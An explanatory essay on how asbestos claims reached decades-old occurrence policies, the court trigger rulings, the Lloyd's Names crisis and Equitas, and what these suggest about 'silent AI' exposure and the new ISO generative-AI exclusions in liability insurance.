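# Asbestos claims, the Lloyd's crisis and what they suggest about insuring AI

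## How asbestos claims reached insurance policies sold decades earlier

Writers on AI insurance often cite asbestos as a well-documented case in which insurers paid for a harm they had never priced, under policies they had sold decades earlier. *Evolution of Mass Torts*, an overview of emerging lawsuits by the claims consultancy Alan Gray, lists AI among the risks that share asbestos's long delay between harm and claim. In *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution*, the legal scholar Abraham (2021) treats the asbestos history as an example of what courts may face when people sue over new technologies.

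Asbestos is a strong, heat-resistant mineral that manufacturers put into insulation, cement, paint and tiles for much of the twentieth century. When people breathe the dust, its fibres lodge in their lungs and can cause asbestosis (progressive scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen). *Asbestos Litigation*, a 1982 law review note, estimated that eight to eleven million American workers had been exposed since the start of the Second World War. Lawsuits by exposed workers became the standard example of long-tail liability, in which claims arrive years or decades after the insurer sold the policy.

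### What an occurrence policy covers

A liability policy covers what a business legally owes to other people. The business pays a fixed premium, and the insurer defends it against lawsuits and pays damages up to a stated limit. The standard US version is the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, which insurers usually write on an occurrence basis.

An occurrence policy covers injury that happens during its term, however late the claim. A claims-made policy covers only claims made during its term or a set reporting period. If asbestos injured a worker's lungs in 1960 and the worker sued in 1985, a claims-made policy from 1960 would owe nothing, but an occurrence policy from that year could owe damages up to its full limit. The insurer set the premium using what it knew in 1960 and cannot raise it afterwards. US insurers sought state approval for a claims-made version of the CGL policy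 only in 1985 and 1986, after selling occurrence cover for decades.

### Latency, and who knew what

Latency is the time between exposure to a harm and the appearance of the injury. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, the appeal ruling that opened the way to mass suits, Judge Wisdom (1973) put it at ten to twenty-five years or more for asbestosis. Studies of South Korean patients give longer averages. *Latency Period Among Asbestosis Cases in South Korea* (2025) reports about 45 years for asbestosis, and *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics* (2022) reports 33.7 years for mesothelioma. *Malignant mesothelioma incidence by nation-wide cancer registry* gives a range of 20 to 50 years for mesothelioma, with heavily exposed people falling ill sooner. A liability insurer could therefore cover an asbestos manufacturer for decades and receive very few claims.

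Doctors published the first descriptions of asbestos disease in 1918, and according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*, American and Canadian insurers soon began refusing to insure asbestos workers because of the cost of their illnesses. Other insurers still sold liability cover to the manufacturers into the 1970s. Wisdom's opinion describes a 1924 English case of a person who had woven asbestos for twenty years, the first US compensation claim in 1927, and general acceptance of the danger by the mid-1930s.

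Latency also led researchers to underestimate the disease. A 1945 survey of insulation workers in US Navy shipyards found three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe, but 95 percent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short a time for most asbestosis to show.

Manufacturers had less excuse than their insurers. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* describes company doctors before the 1970s who knew the literature on industrial carcinogens but usually had no authority even to tell workers about it. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* says that the industry hired consultants to cast doubt on the health effects, which delayed knowledge of the link with cancer. Clarence Borel, the insulation worker in the 1973 case, testified that he knew the dust was bad for him but that he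 and his fellow workers thought it dissolved in the lungs.

### How *Borel* opened the way to mass suits

Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 to 1969, when a lung biopsy showed asbestosis. The next year, surgeons removed his right lung and found mesothelioma. He had sued the manufacturers of the insulation he handled for never warning him, but he died before the trial. The jury found the manufacturers strictly liable, and the Fifth Circuit appeals court affirmed. Strict liability meant that they were responsible for selling an unreasonably dangerous product whether or not they had been careless. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), the court held that the manufacturers had failed to test their products and had ignored science that had been public for over thirty years.

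The ruling mattered to insurers because it let any worker with a similar history bring a similar case. It also made each manufacturer that had contributed to a worker's illness liable for all of the damages ("joint and several" liability), because no one could tell which exposure had caused the disease. A worker therefore did not have to prove whose product he had breathed in which year.

Writing for the Sixth Circuit in 1980, Judge Keith called the resulting lawsuits an "avalanche". The case concerned the insurance policies of the manufacturer Forty-Eight Insulations, which faced 251 suits when the trial court ruled on its insurance in 1978, over 800 by the end of that year and more than 1,370 by the summer of 1979. The litigation had started small. Eagle-Picher, one of the companies Borel sued, settled its part of the case in 1971 for $6,225.55 and had $22,028.78 in lawyers' fees. Eagle-Picher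 and its insurer, Liberty Mutual, disagreed about whether the policy applied, and Liberty Mutual paid half the settlement and $7,000 of the fees.

### Which policy year pays

The CGL wording required bodily injury "during the policy period". An injury from a car crash is easy to date, but one from asbestos could develop over decades. A worker might breathe asbestos in the 1950s, develop scarring through the 1960s and be diagnosed in the 1980s, while the manufacturer changed insurers several times. The rule that decides which years' policies must cover an injury is called the trigger. Between 1980 and 1982, three federal appeals courts interpreted nearly identical wording and adopted three different triggers.

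Keith's court chose the exposure trigger, under which every policy in force while the worker was breathing the fibres had to cover the claim. Doctors had testified that tissue damage begins shortly after inhalation and builds up with each further dose, and the court counted that damage as bodily injury. It then divided the cost by years of exposure. If a worker was exposed for nine years, and insurer A covered three, insurer B covered three and the manufacturer was uninsured for the other three, each would pay a third. A dissenting judge objected that some people inhale asbestos and never fall ill, and would have started the cover when an X-ray could first reveal the disease.

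The manifestation trigger places the whole claim on the policy in force when the disease appears. The First Circuit adopted it in *Eagle-Picher Industries Inc v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982), holding that a disease appears when a doctor could reasonably have diagnosed it. The court relied on the ordinary meaning of "injury". One expert had testified that over 90 percent of city dwellers have some scarring from asbestos, and few of them would say that they had suffered an injury. When the same parties returned to court five years later, Judge Coffin, who had written the first opinion, conceded that working out when a disease became diagnosable was "no easy task". Layton argues in *Manifestation* that the court had misapplied both the medical evidence and the principles of contract interpretation.

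Under the continuous trigger, every policy in force from first exposure to diagnosis must cover the claim, including those from years when the worker had stopped inhaling fibres but the damage was still developing. The rule comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), a case about an insulation maker facing over 6,000 suits. The court considered how each narrower rule would affect a company that had bought insurance in good faith. If only manifestation triggered cover, Keene would have had none for diseases appearing after about 1976, when insurers stopped selling adequate asbestos cover because they foresaw the claims. If only exposure triggered cover, a company would have had none for illnesses that emerged during its policy but began with exposure in an earlier, uninsured year. The court reasoned that either rule would deprive the company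 of the certainty it had paid for.

The D.C. Circuit also held that each triggered insurer owed the full amount of the claim, up to its limit. Hartford, one of Keene's insurers, objected that this gave Keene the benefit of insurance it had never bought. Judge Patricia Wald, concurring, would have made Keene bear a share of the cost for the years it was uninsured. The majority replied that Keene could collect under only one policy for each injury, even if it had paid for several.

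Keene could use only one policy per injury, but it could choose a different policy for each claimant. It could send one worker's claim to its 1965 policy and another's to its 1972 policy, even if the two had worked side by side for the same years. Once claims had used up one year's limit, Keene could turn to another year's policy. The insurers then had to settle among themselves who owed what.

No single rule won everywhere, because state law governs how insurance contracts are interpreted. The facts of the three cases also favoured different rules. Forty-Eight had carried insurance since 1955, through much of the period of exposure, so the exposure trigger suited it. Eagle-Picher had no insurance before 1968, and most of the harmful exposure took place before then, so the manifestation trigger gave it more cover than the exposure trigger would have. US courts generally read ambiguous policies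 in the policyholder's favour, and the courts in both cases invoked that principle, though the First Circuit thought the wording plain enough without it. The continuous trigger has since become the majority rule among the jurisdictions that have decided the question, according to the Connecticut Law Tribune's *Connecticut Supreme Court Takes Key Pro-Policyholder Views On Asbestos Coverage* (2019). Connecticut's highest court adopted it in 2019, thirty-eight years after *Keene*.

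### A worked example

A hypothetical manufacturer has $10m of total cover for each year from 1955 to 1985. All its claimants were exposed from 1955 to 1970 and diagnosed in 1985, and their claims come to $400m.

| Trigger | Policy years that respond | Cover within reach | Left with the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestation | 1985 only | $10m | $390m |
| Exposure | 1955–1970 (16 years) | $160m | $240m |
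| Continuous | 1955–1985 (31 years) | $310m | $90m |

The example assumes that the $10m caps all claims on a given year, that every insurer is solvent, that no policy has a deductible or an asbestos exclusion, and that defence costs are zero. It also assumes many claimants with modest individual claims, so that the company can fill each year's limit exactly. The ALI Adviser's *Allocation in Long-Tail Harm Claims Covered by Occurrence-Based Policies* describes a split among US courts. Some let the policyholder collect a whole claim from any one triggered policy ("all sums"), while others require the claim to be spread across the years ("pro rata"). The choice makes no difference here, because $400m spread evenly comes to $25m a year over sixteen years or about $13m a year over thirty-one, and both exceed the $10m limit.

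The least realistic assumption is that cover continued to 1985. If insurers had withdrawn it after 1975, the manifestation trigger would yield nothing, the exposure trigger would still yield $160m, and the continuous trigger would yield $210m. These figures illustrate the D.C. Circuit's worry. The choice of trigger could multiply the insurers' bill many times over even if no more workers fell ill. Judges made that choice long after the insurers had spent or invested the premiums.

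Large manufacturers also bought excess policies, which pay once claims exhaust the primary cover. In 1977 Liberty Mutual told Eagle-Picher that claims would soon use up its limits for 1974 and 1975, and Eagle-Picher notified its excess insurers, some of them in London. According to the Insurance Coverage Law Bulletin (2002), many large manufacturers preferred to buy excess cover at Lloyd's, which had written many policies in the years of heavy asbestos use. Lloyd's individual investors, the Names, could therefore have to pay claims that exceeded the primary cover.

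### Why reserves fell short

Insurers set money aside in an IBNR reserve (for claims "incurred but not reported") to pay claims on past policies that have yet to arrive. They usually estimate how much they need from the pattern of claims on older policies. If four-fifths of the claims on a typical year's policies arrive within five years, an insurer can estimate the total by multiplying the five-year count by 1.25. This method failed for asbestos because an insurer might have received almost no asbestos claims twenty years after selling a policy, so its estimate of the total would also have been close to zero.

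Even after the suits began, past claims were a poor guide to future ones, because the trigger rulings changed which policies had to pay and the list of defendants changed too. Insurance Journal (2001) described a wave of defendants with few or no earlier asbestos claims, whose insurers would have had little data for projecting losses. The American Academy of Actuaries (2003) counted 28 asbestos-related bankruptcy filings in 2000–2002, compared with three to eight in earlier three-year periods. Where liability was joint and several, when one manufacturer collapsed, the solvent ones and their insurers had to pay more.

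Estimates of the cost of asbestos claims kept rising. In 2001 the actuarial firm Tillinghast raised its estimate of the total to between $55bn and $65bn. Around the end of 2016 Carrier Management reported that the rating agency AM Best had raised its estimate for US property and casualty insurers alone by $15bn, to $100bn. AM Best attributed the increase to changing litigation and longer lives, according to Insurance Insider's *Asbestos loss outlook rises to $100bn for US carriers*. Policyholder Pulse cites an AM Best figure of $121bn for what insurers had paid by 2024, which includes environmental claims as well as asbestos. These totals add together dollars from different decades, and insurers earned investment income on the money until they paid it out, so the burden was lighter than if the same sum had been due all at once.

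Insurers' asbestos bill is still growing. US insurers' net incurred asbestos losses rose nearly 29 percent in 2024, to $1.27bn, according to a November 2025 S&P Global Market Intelligence report covered in Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025). Their reserves fell to $12.37bn because they paid out $1.49bn that year, more than they added. Reserves normally shrink after insurers stop selling a type of cover, but insurers would have had little to add if their earlier reserves had been adequate. At the 2024 rate of payment, the remaining money would last a little over eight years. Payments should decline as the exposed generation dies, but in 2001 most epidemiologists expected claims to continue until 2050, and the insurer Travelers added another $277m to its asbestos reserves in the third quarter of 2025.

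## How the losses fell on investors at Lloyd's

Lloyd's is a market where many separate insurers do business. When US manufacturers bought excess cover there, investors called Names backed the policies with their own wealth. The insurers had no shareholders to absorb a loss.

### Names, syndicates and the three-year account

A Name joined one or more syndicates, groups of investors for whom a single professional underwriter wrote policies. A firm called a managing agent employed the underwriter, and a members' agent advised the Name on which syndicates to join. Each Name owed only a personal share of the syndicate's claims. *Lloyd's of London*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes the phrase "each for his part and not one for another" for this arrangement. Liability for that share was unlimited, so a Name with 1 percent of a syndicate that lost £50m owed £500,000, even if they had to sell possessions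 to pay it.

People accepted these terms because membership had long been profitable. A Name could leave money invested elsewhere and earn a second return by pledging it to back insurance policies, and the tax treatment was favourable. In 1970 Lloyd's lowered the wealth it required of new members. *Delusions of competence*, by the historian Pearson (2019), reports that membership then grew from 6,000 to over 32,000 by 1988, and that many of the newcomers were less wealthy than earlier Names and knew little about insurance.

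A syndicate was a venture for one year. The 1982 and 1983 syndicates might share a number and an underwriter, but they were separate groups with separate accounts. Lloyd's worked out each year's profit or loss two years after that year ended, so the 1982 result came at the end of 1984. By then an underwriter could usually make a fair estimate of what was still to pay on a ship or a warehouse, but most of the claims on a liability policy covering asbestos might still be decades away.

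### How a 1955 policy reached a 1982 investor

Syndicates closed a year of business through a transaction called reinsurance to close. The fullest public account of it is in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Jaffray & Ors v Society of Lloyd's* (2002), a fraud case brought by Names. At the end of the third year, the underwriter added up the reported claims that the syndicate had not yet paid and estimated those incurred but not reported (IBNR). The closing year's Names paid the total as a premium to the next year's Names, who took over all remaining liabilities. The closing Names divided what was left as profit. Because they had earlier taken over the previous year's liabilities in the same way, each transfer included the liabilities from all the syndicate's old policies.

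Suppose a syndicate insured an American insulation manufacturer in 1955. The invented figures below follow that one policy, ignoring investment income and assuming the syndicate pays no claims on it before 1986.

| Syndicate year | Closes at the end of | Received from the year before | Paid to the year after | Cost to that year's Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1957 | nothing | £1,000 | £1,000 |
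| 1981 | 1983 | £80,000 | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| 1982 | 1984 | £100,000 | £500,000 | £400,000 |
| 1983 | 1985 | £500,000 | £800,000 | £300,000 |

The 1955 Names kept all but £1,000 of the original premium. A Name who began underwriting in 1982 with a 1 percent share owes £4,000 on a policy sold twenty-seven years earlier, and would owe £200,000 if the syndicate had fifty such policies. Nobody in the example cheated, but the 1981 Names paid too little because the underwriter's estimate was too low, and the 1982 Names had to make up the difference when the estimate rose.

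One underwriter set the price of this bargain on behalf of both the Names who were leaving and the Names who were taking over. An auditor had to be satisfied that the price was fair to both. Lloyd's acknowledged in the brochure it gave applicants in 1981 that the premium had sometimes proved inadequate and that the new syndicate had then borne the loss.

The errors would have done less harm if membership had been stable. Someone who belonged to the same syndicate from 1955 to 1985 would have taken inflated profits early and paid for them later. Richard Outhwaite, an underwriter, said in a witness statement that most Names on each new year had also been on the previous one. But membership had tripled during the 1970s, so a large share of the people paying in the 1980s had never received the profits of the 1950s and 1960s. Outhwaite also recalled that underwriters had often set the price too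 high, because Names paying high rates of income tax preferred to leave profits in reserve, a practice the tax authorities attacked in 1984. The Court of Appeal, however, found that syndicates exposed to asbestos had reserved too little from the 1950s to the 1980s.

### Years that could not close

An underwriter who could not put a fair price on the remaining claims was supposed to leave the year open. This protected the next year's Names but kept the current ones liable until somebody could close the account. Resigning from Lloyd's did not end their liability, and if they died it passed to their estates.

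At the end of 1987, 76 syndicates had 120 open years between them. A paper for the Committee of Lloyd's, the market's governing body, attributed 56 percent of those open years to asbestos and other US liability business. By March 1993, a Lloyd's panel had found 26,000 Names on open years with asbestos or pollution liabilities, and its chairman estimated that 15,000 to 17,000 were already suing agents and underwriters.

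### The Outhwaite syndicate

Reinsurance to close moved old liabilities forward within one syndicate. An underwriter could also buy a run-off policy from another syndicate, which agreed to pay the old claims as they came in. Between 1974 and 1982, three well-known underwriters, including Outhwaite, sold run-off policies heavily exposed to asbestos.

One buyer was Murray Lawrence, then a deputy chairman of Lloyd's. In 1982 his syndicate bought a policy that would pay its old claims above $55m, with no upper limit. Outhwaite's syndicates took two-thirds of the risk and another underwriter took the rest. That March the chairman of the Lloyd's Audit Committee was already worried that asbestos liabilities could build up in a few syndicates this way.

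In January 1987 Outhwaite wrote to his Names that he was questioning the basis of some of the policies. His syndicates' 1982 account contributed about £85m of losses to the non-marine market's results for 1985, which would otherwise have shown a profit. The law firm Freshfields, reporting to the Names in 1988, criticised Outhwaite for not investigating asbestosis more thoroughly and for giving too little weight to how the risks would add up. But it advised that a lawsuit would probably fail.

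The Names sued anyway. The trial opened in October 1991, and the parties settled early in 1992, before judgment. Mitchell, in *Subrogation and Insurance Law*, puts the settlement at £116m for 987 Names, an average of about £117,500 each. Of the total, £80m related to losses for which the syndicate had already demanded cash.

Some members suspected that the sellers of these liabilities had known more than Outhwaite. John Donner, who worked in the market, could not see why intelligent underwriters would have written such policies if they had been fully informed. A panel appointed by Lloyd's investigated in 1989 and found no prima facie case of misconduct, and a second inquiry in 1995 agreed.

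### The London market spiral

Asbestos caused only part of the losses at Lloyd's. Between 1987 and 1990 insurers also faced a run of catastrophes, including the explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and Hurricane Hugo in 1989. Latency played no part in these losses, so the Names who paid were mostly on the syndicate years that had taken the risk. The way the market had arranged its reinsurance ruined many of them.

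Insurers usually protect themselves against catastrophes with excess of loss reinsurance. The insurer bears claims up to a fixed amount, and the reinsurer pays the part above it, up to a limit. This spreads a large loss widely if the reinsurers are outside the market. At Lloyd's, many syndicates bought this cover from one another, so a claim passed on by one syndicate could come back to it through another.

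Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* gives an example with two insurers. Each bears its first $1m of losses and buys $9m of cover above that from the other. Insurer A suffers a $3m loss, keeps $1m and claims $2m from B. B keeps $1m and claims the other $1m from A. A has already borne its first $1m, so it claims the money back from B. The same $1m passes back and forth until A has used up its $9m of cover and has to bear it. A loses $2m in total and B loses $1m, but the two have made gross payments of $20m on a loss of $3m.

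With hundreds of contracts, nobody could tell in advance whose cover would run out first. Claims from Piper Alpha reportedly came to about ten times the insured loss. Underwriters at the top of the spiral had charged low premiums because only an enormous disaster seemed likely to reach them, but a moderate one could reach them too after being reinsured enough times. Pearson adds that brokers and agents earned commission or fees on each round of reinsurance, and that this business made up over a quarter of the Lloyd's total by 1990.

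Lloyd's therefore bore far more of these losses than its usual position in the market would suggest. Bain cites estimates that it bore 55 percent of the loss from Piper Alpha and 36 percent of that from Hugo. An estimate from the mid-1980s had put its likely share of the losses from a major US storm at about 15 percent. Bad luck also contributed. An actuary calculated that the chance of large losses as heavy as those of 1989 was 1 in 125 in any given year.

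### How much each cause cost

Lloyd's reported a loss of $831.8m for 1988, its first overall loss in 21 years, and blamed it on Piper Alpha, pollution and asbestos, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lloyd's of London Reports $831.8 Million in Red Ink*. The Independent reported that when Lloyd's announced a loss of more than £2bn for 1991, its chairman put the cumulative losses at £6.7bn. A common figure for the total losses from 1988 to 1992 is about £8bn, but the Royal Gazette's *Big losses for Lloyd's of London* gives $14.22bn, which is nearer £9bn at mid-1990s exchange rates.

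There is no reliable breakdown of this £8bn total by cause. The closest is an estimate by Chatset, a firm that analysed Lloyd's results, that certain syndicates lost about £3.5bn on spiral-type business in 1989–1992. Dividing one figure by the other would not give the spiral's share of the total, because the £3.5bn leaves out 1988 and counts losses in one line of business, while the £8bn is what remained after profitable syndicates had offset some of the market's losses.

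Figures for single years don't give a consistent picture. The Independent reported that Chatset expected a £1.6bn loss for 1990, with £450m of it coming from the spiral. For 1991, syndicates added about £1bn to their reserves for old policies, mainly for asbestos and US pollution, and this made up as much as half of that year's loss. Losses from each cause clearly ran into billions of pounds, but a more exact estimate would be hard to defend.

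The liability losses started earlier. For the 1983 year, general liability brought in about 12 percent of Lloyd's premiums and was the only one of nine classes of business to lose money. The market as a whole still made a profit, so someone looking at the overall results in the mid-1980s could easily have missed the liability losses.

### Did Lloyd's recruit Names to share a loss it knew about?

Many Names came to believe that Lloyd's had known what asbestos would cost and had brought in new members to help pay for it. They called the supposed policy "recruit to dilute". Sir William Jaffray, who began underwriting in 1982, and about 200 others pursued the allegation through the English courts.

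Their best evidence dated from early 1982. On 24 February the accountants Neville Russell wrote to Lloyd's on behalf of firms that audited most of the syndicates. They referred to "the impossibility of determining the liability in respect of asbestosis" and asked for instructions. Without an estimate of the liability, nobody could set a fair price for closing a year. On 16 March the committee responsible for membership decided not to mention asbestos specifically in the briefing for interviews with applicants. The next day the Committee of Lloyd's considered a draft letter that required agents to inform their Names about asbestos, and softened the requirement to strong advice. Lawrence signed the letter on 18 March. It also advised agents to hold the higher of the reserves implied by the exposure and manifestation triggers, and to consider leaving a year open if asbestos made up a material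 part of its reserves.

The Names had to prove deceit, because earlier rulings had established that Lloyd's owed them no duty of care. They had to show that Lloyd's had made a false statement of fact, rather than just stayed silent about a danger, and that it knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

Mr Justice Cresswell rejected the Names' claim in November 2000. He held that the brochures did not contain the statements they complained of, and that nobody had been dishonest. But he was scathing about competence. Insurance Times reported that he described a "staggering" catalogue of failings and criticised the practice of fitting long-tail business into an annual venture.

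In July 2002 the Court of Appeal accepted more of the Names' case. It held that the brochures did tell applicants that a rigorous audit system produced reasonable estimates of outstanding liabilities, including unreported claims. It also held that this was untrue throughout the disputed period, 1978 to 1988. The appeal still failed because the Names had not proved that the people running Lloyd's disbelieved the statement. Auditors whose firms had joined in the 1982 letter went on to approve syndicate accounts without qualification. In March 1982 a senior underwriter had told the auditors that 50,000 new claims over ten years seemed realistic. Claims reached about 100,000 by the end of 1988 and about 450,000 by 2000.

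The finding that Lloyd's acted honestly is easier to accept for 1982 than for the later years. An independent legal panel concluded in 1993 that criticism of the decision to close the 1979 account relied on hindsight, but that closing years with long-tail US liabilities became gradually more questionable from 1985. In 1995 a parliamentary committee criticised the information given to recruits from the mid-1980s, though it rejected the theory that the recruitment policy was dishonest. The appeal judges later said they felt "great anxiety" that Names had kept joining affected syndicates, and saw no sign that anyone at the centre had considered warning them. The courts cleared Lloyd's of fraud but did not reject the complaint that new members took on a growing risk without a proper warning.

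### Reconstruction and Renewal, and Equitas

By 1995 the lawsuits threatened the market itself. Names were refusing to pay, and the chairman, David Rowland, told members that he did not believe Lloyd's could survive in anything like its existing form without radical action. His plan, Reconstruction and Renewal, would provide a payment to settle the litigation and create a new company, Equitas, to take over the old policies.

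In July 1996 Lloyd's offered Names a settlement worth £3.2bn. About £1.1bn of this came from settling claims against agents, their insurers and auditors. A Name who accepted gave up all claims relating to 1992 and earlier years and paid a premium to Equitas, which reinsured the liabilities from those years. Almost 95 percent of the more than 33,000 Names accepted. The courts held that the 1,752 who refused owed the Equitas premium anyway. Jaffray's group made their fraud allegations mostly as counterclaims when Lloyd's sued for that money. After the appeal, The Independent reported that 215 of them faced bankruptcy over the £50m Lloyd's said they owed.

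Pricing the transfer required the estimate that the auditors had called impossible in 1982. Producing it took three years and cost more than £100m. Equitas began with about £15bn of liabilities and slightly more in assets. By 2005 it had paid around $7bn in asbestos settlements and still held about $4.3bn for future liability claims, according to Insurance Journal (2005).

The Names remained liable to policyholders after Equitas reinsured them, because reinsurance does not cancel the original promise. If Equitas had run out of money, policyholders could have pursued the Names again. In 2007 National Indemnity, part of Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, took over the running of Equitas and its assets and provided $5.7bn of cover beyond the existing reserves. It added $1.3bn in 2009. On 30 June that year a court-approved transfer moved the liabilities to a new company, Equitas Insurance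 Limited, and ended the Names' responsibility under English law. The claims continue. In *Royal & Sun Alliance Insurance Limited & Ors v Equitas Insurance Limited*, a 2025 High Court case, insurers sought reinsurance money for sums they had paid under a 2001 settlement covering asbestos and welding products.

Lloyd's also needed new investors. Its capital had fallen from £11.4bn in 1991 to £8.8bn as Names left, according to The Independent. From the start of 1994 it admitted limited-liability companies, which could lose only the capital they committed. Pearson reports that they soon supplied 80 percent of the market's capacity, while the number of individual Names collapsed. Equitas kept the pre-1993 policies away from these companies, which were unlikely to invest if accepting their first closing premium could mean taking on a policy from 1955.

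## From asbestos exclusions to AI exclusions

Equitas dealt with policies Lloyd's had already sold. American insurers had changed their new policies in the mid-1980s to avoid another wave of claims like those over asbestos.

### What insurers changed in the mid-1980s

Insulation makers such as Keene had lost adequate asbestos cover by about 1976, but other businesses kept theirs for another decade. In *R.T. Vanderbilt Co., Inc. v. Hartford Accident & Indemnity Co.*, a dispute over a talc miner's insurance, a Connecticut trial court found that insurers regularly sold occurrence cover for asbestos claims through 1985. By 1986, mining and chemical companies could generally buy only claims-made policies, and these excluded asbestos. Vanderbilt found a single exception between then and 2008, a 2003 policy that paid up to $1m per occurrence. The insurer refused to renew the asbestos cover after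 a year.

Insurers also tightened an older exclusion for pollution. Since 1973 the standard CGL policy had excluded pollution unless the release was "sudden and accidental". As PropertyCasualty360's *History of the CGL Policy* (2016) explains, policyholders argued that even a tank that leaked for years had started leaking suddenly, and courts disagreed about whether the exception then applied. In 1986 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording, removed the exception. PropertyCasualty360's *A Discourse on the Pollution Exclusion* (2023) calls the resulting exclusion "nearly absolute".

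The 1986 revision also gave insurers a claims-made version of the CGL policy. It applies only to harmful events that happen on or after a "retroactive date", according to PropertyCasualty360's *Claims-Made Umbrella Policy Features* (2015). An insurer could set that date at the start of its first policy and avoid paying for earlier events.

The Independent reported that prosecutors in 19 states had sued, alleging that insurers had colluded to deny local governments pollution cover. The claims-made form never replaced the occurrence form. When the litigation reached the Supreme Court in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), the insurers' lawyer said that 98 percent of CGL policies were still on occurrence forms. His clients were accused of restricting occurrence cover, so he had a reason to choose a high figure. But even a much lower figure would mean that most insurers were still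 selling long-tail policies, though with asbestos and most pollution excluded.

### Why exclusions did not help with old policies

An exclusion changes only the policy that contains it. From 1986, Vanderbilt's insurers could refuse to cover asbestos, but they still owed money under the occurrence policies they had already sold.

The same is true of pollution. Judge Lynch described a policy that covered a predecessor of the Dole Food Company from October 1968 to October 1971. Residents of Carson, California, sued in 2009 over contaminated land and groundwater. The company and its insurer settled, and assigned $20m of the cost to this policy, which had ended thirty-eight years before the suit. The insurer then sought reinsurance money from Equitas.

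New exclusions could increase what the older insurers owed. Courts that divide a claim pro rata may charge the policyholder for any year it chose to go uninsured. The *Vanderbilt* court declined to charge the company for the years after March 1986, because it had bought the only asbestos cover it could get. Suppose a disease developed evenly from 1976 to 1995, and the company had ten years of cover followed by ten years of exclusions. The older insurers would pay half the claim if a court charged the company for the excluded years, but all of it, up to their limits, under the *Vanderbilt* approach.

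### Silent cyber

In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread through company networks around the world and destroyed data. Many property and liability policies did not mention cyber attacks, so insurers could owe money for losses they had never priced. The industry called this "silent cyber". *Lloyd's Moves to Address Silent Cyber Risk* (Boyce, 2019) cites a survey by the broker Willis Towers Watson that found industry-wide concern about it. A 2019 stress test estimated that one coordinated attack could cause $85bn to $193bn in economic damage, according to Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's to Require Cyber Cover Clarity in Re/Insurance Policies* (2019).

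Britain's insurance regulator asked insurers in January 2019 to plan how they would reduce their unintended exposure to cyber losses. That July, Lloyd's Market Bulletin Y5258 (Dunn, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*) required every policy either to exclude cyber losses or to state that it covered them. The requirement applied first to policies on the customer's own property that began on or after 1 January 2020, and Lloyd's planned to extend it to liability insurance and treaty reinsurance in 2020 and 2021. If local law prevented a syndicate from changing a policy's wording, the syndicate had to count that policy as covering cyber losses when it added up its exposure.

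Like the 1986 exclusions, Y5258 did not change existing policies. This mattered less for cyber than for asbestos, because a business usually discovers a ransomware attack or a data breach far sooner than a worker discovers asbestosis. Insurers also sold separate cyber policies to replace the cover they removed. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) puts that market at more than $15bn a year in premiums.

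### Silent AI and the policies that might pay

Silent AI is AI-related risk that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. Leung, Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) that it is harder to identify than silent cyber. AI might be the cause of a loss, the product that failed, a tool someone used, or only part of the background.

Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how much weight a temporary platform can bear. The answer is wrong, and in March 2025 the platform collapses and injures a delivery driver. None of the policies below mentions AI.

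| Policy | When it might pay | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's CGL | The driver sues the builder for bodily injury | An exclusion for professional services, if the policy has one |
| Builder's umbrella or excess | The claim exceeds the CGL limit | It often has the same exclusions as the CGL policy |
| Builder's professional liability | The calculation counts as professional work | The policy's definition of professional services |
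| Software company's errors and omissions | Someone sues the company that supplied the chatbot | Many such policies exclude bodily injury |
| Builder's cyber | Probably never | Insurers designed it for data breaches and network failures |

If the injured person were the builder's own employee, workers' compensation insurance would normally pay instead. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, says that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim rather than on the technology. The driver's lawyer could therefore affect which insurer pays by deciding whom to sue and for what.

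The builder's CGL policy is the most likely to pay. According to Insurance Insider, early rulings have tended to hold businesses responsible for the output of the AI tools they use. A Canadian tribunal, for example, held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised. If courts continue this way, much of the liability will fall on ordinary companies and their insurers, not only on AI developers.

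### The ISO endorsements

ISO, now part of the data company Verisk, published its first exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers could use them from January 2026. They are endorsements, optional pages that an insurer attaches to a standard policy. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association for insurance agents, describes three:

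- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury, so the builder would still have cover for the driver.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy form, which covers harm from a company's products or finished work.

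ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" trained on data that can "create content or responses", including text, images, audio, video and code. A chatbot clearly fits this definition, but other systems are harder to classify. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that lets thousands of defective products through a factory's checks. Who pays for the resulting injuries could depend on whether the system's output of "pass" counts as a "response" under ISO's definition.

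A London underwriter told Insurance Insider that the American endorsements deal with chatbots and generative AI but do not effectively address AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The endorsements may apply more widely than that, because most current agents run on language models, which fit ISO's definition of generative AI. An insurer could therefore argue that whatever an agent does arises out of generative AI.

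### How far "arising out of" reaches

CG 40 47 sets no minimum for how much of the work AI must have done. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes (2026) quotes a researcher who warns that a contractor could lose cover after using AI for a single estimate or design decision, if that work contributed to the claim. The builder's one question to the chatbot would probably be enough for the exclusion to apply.

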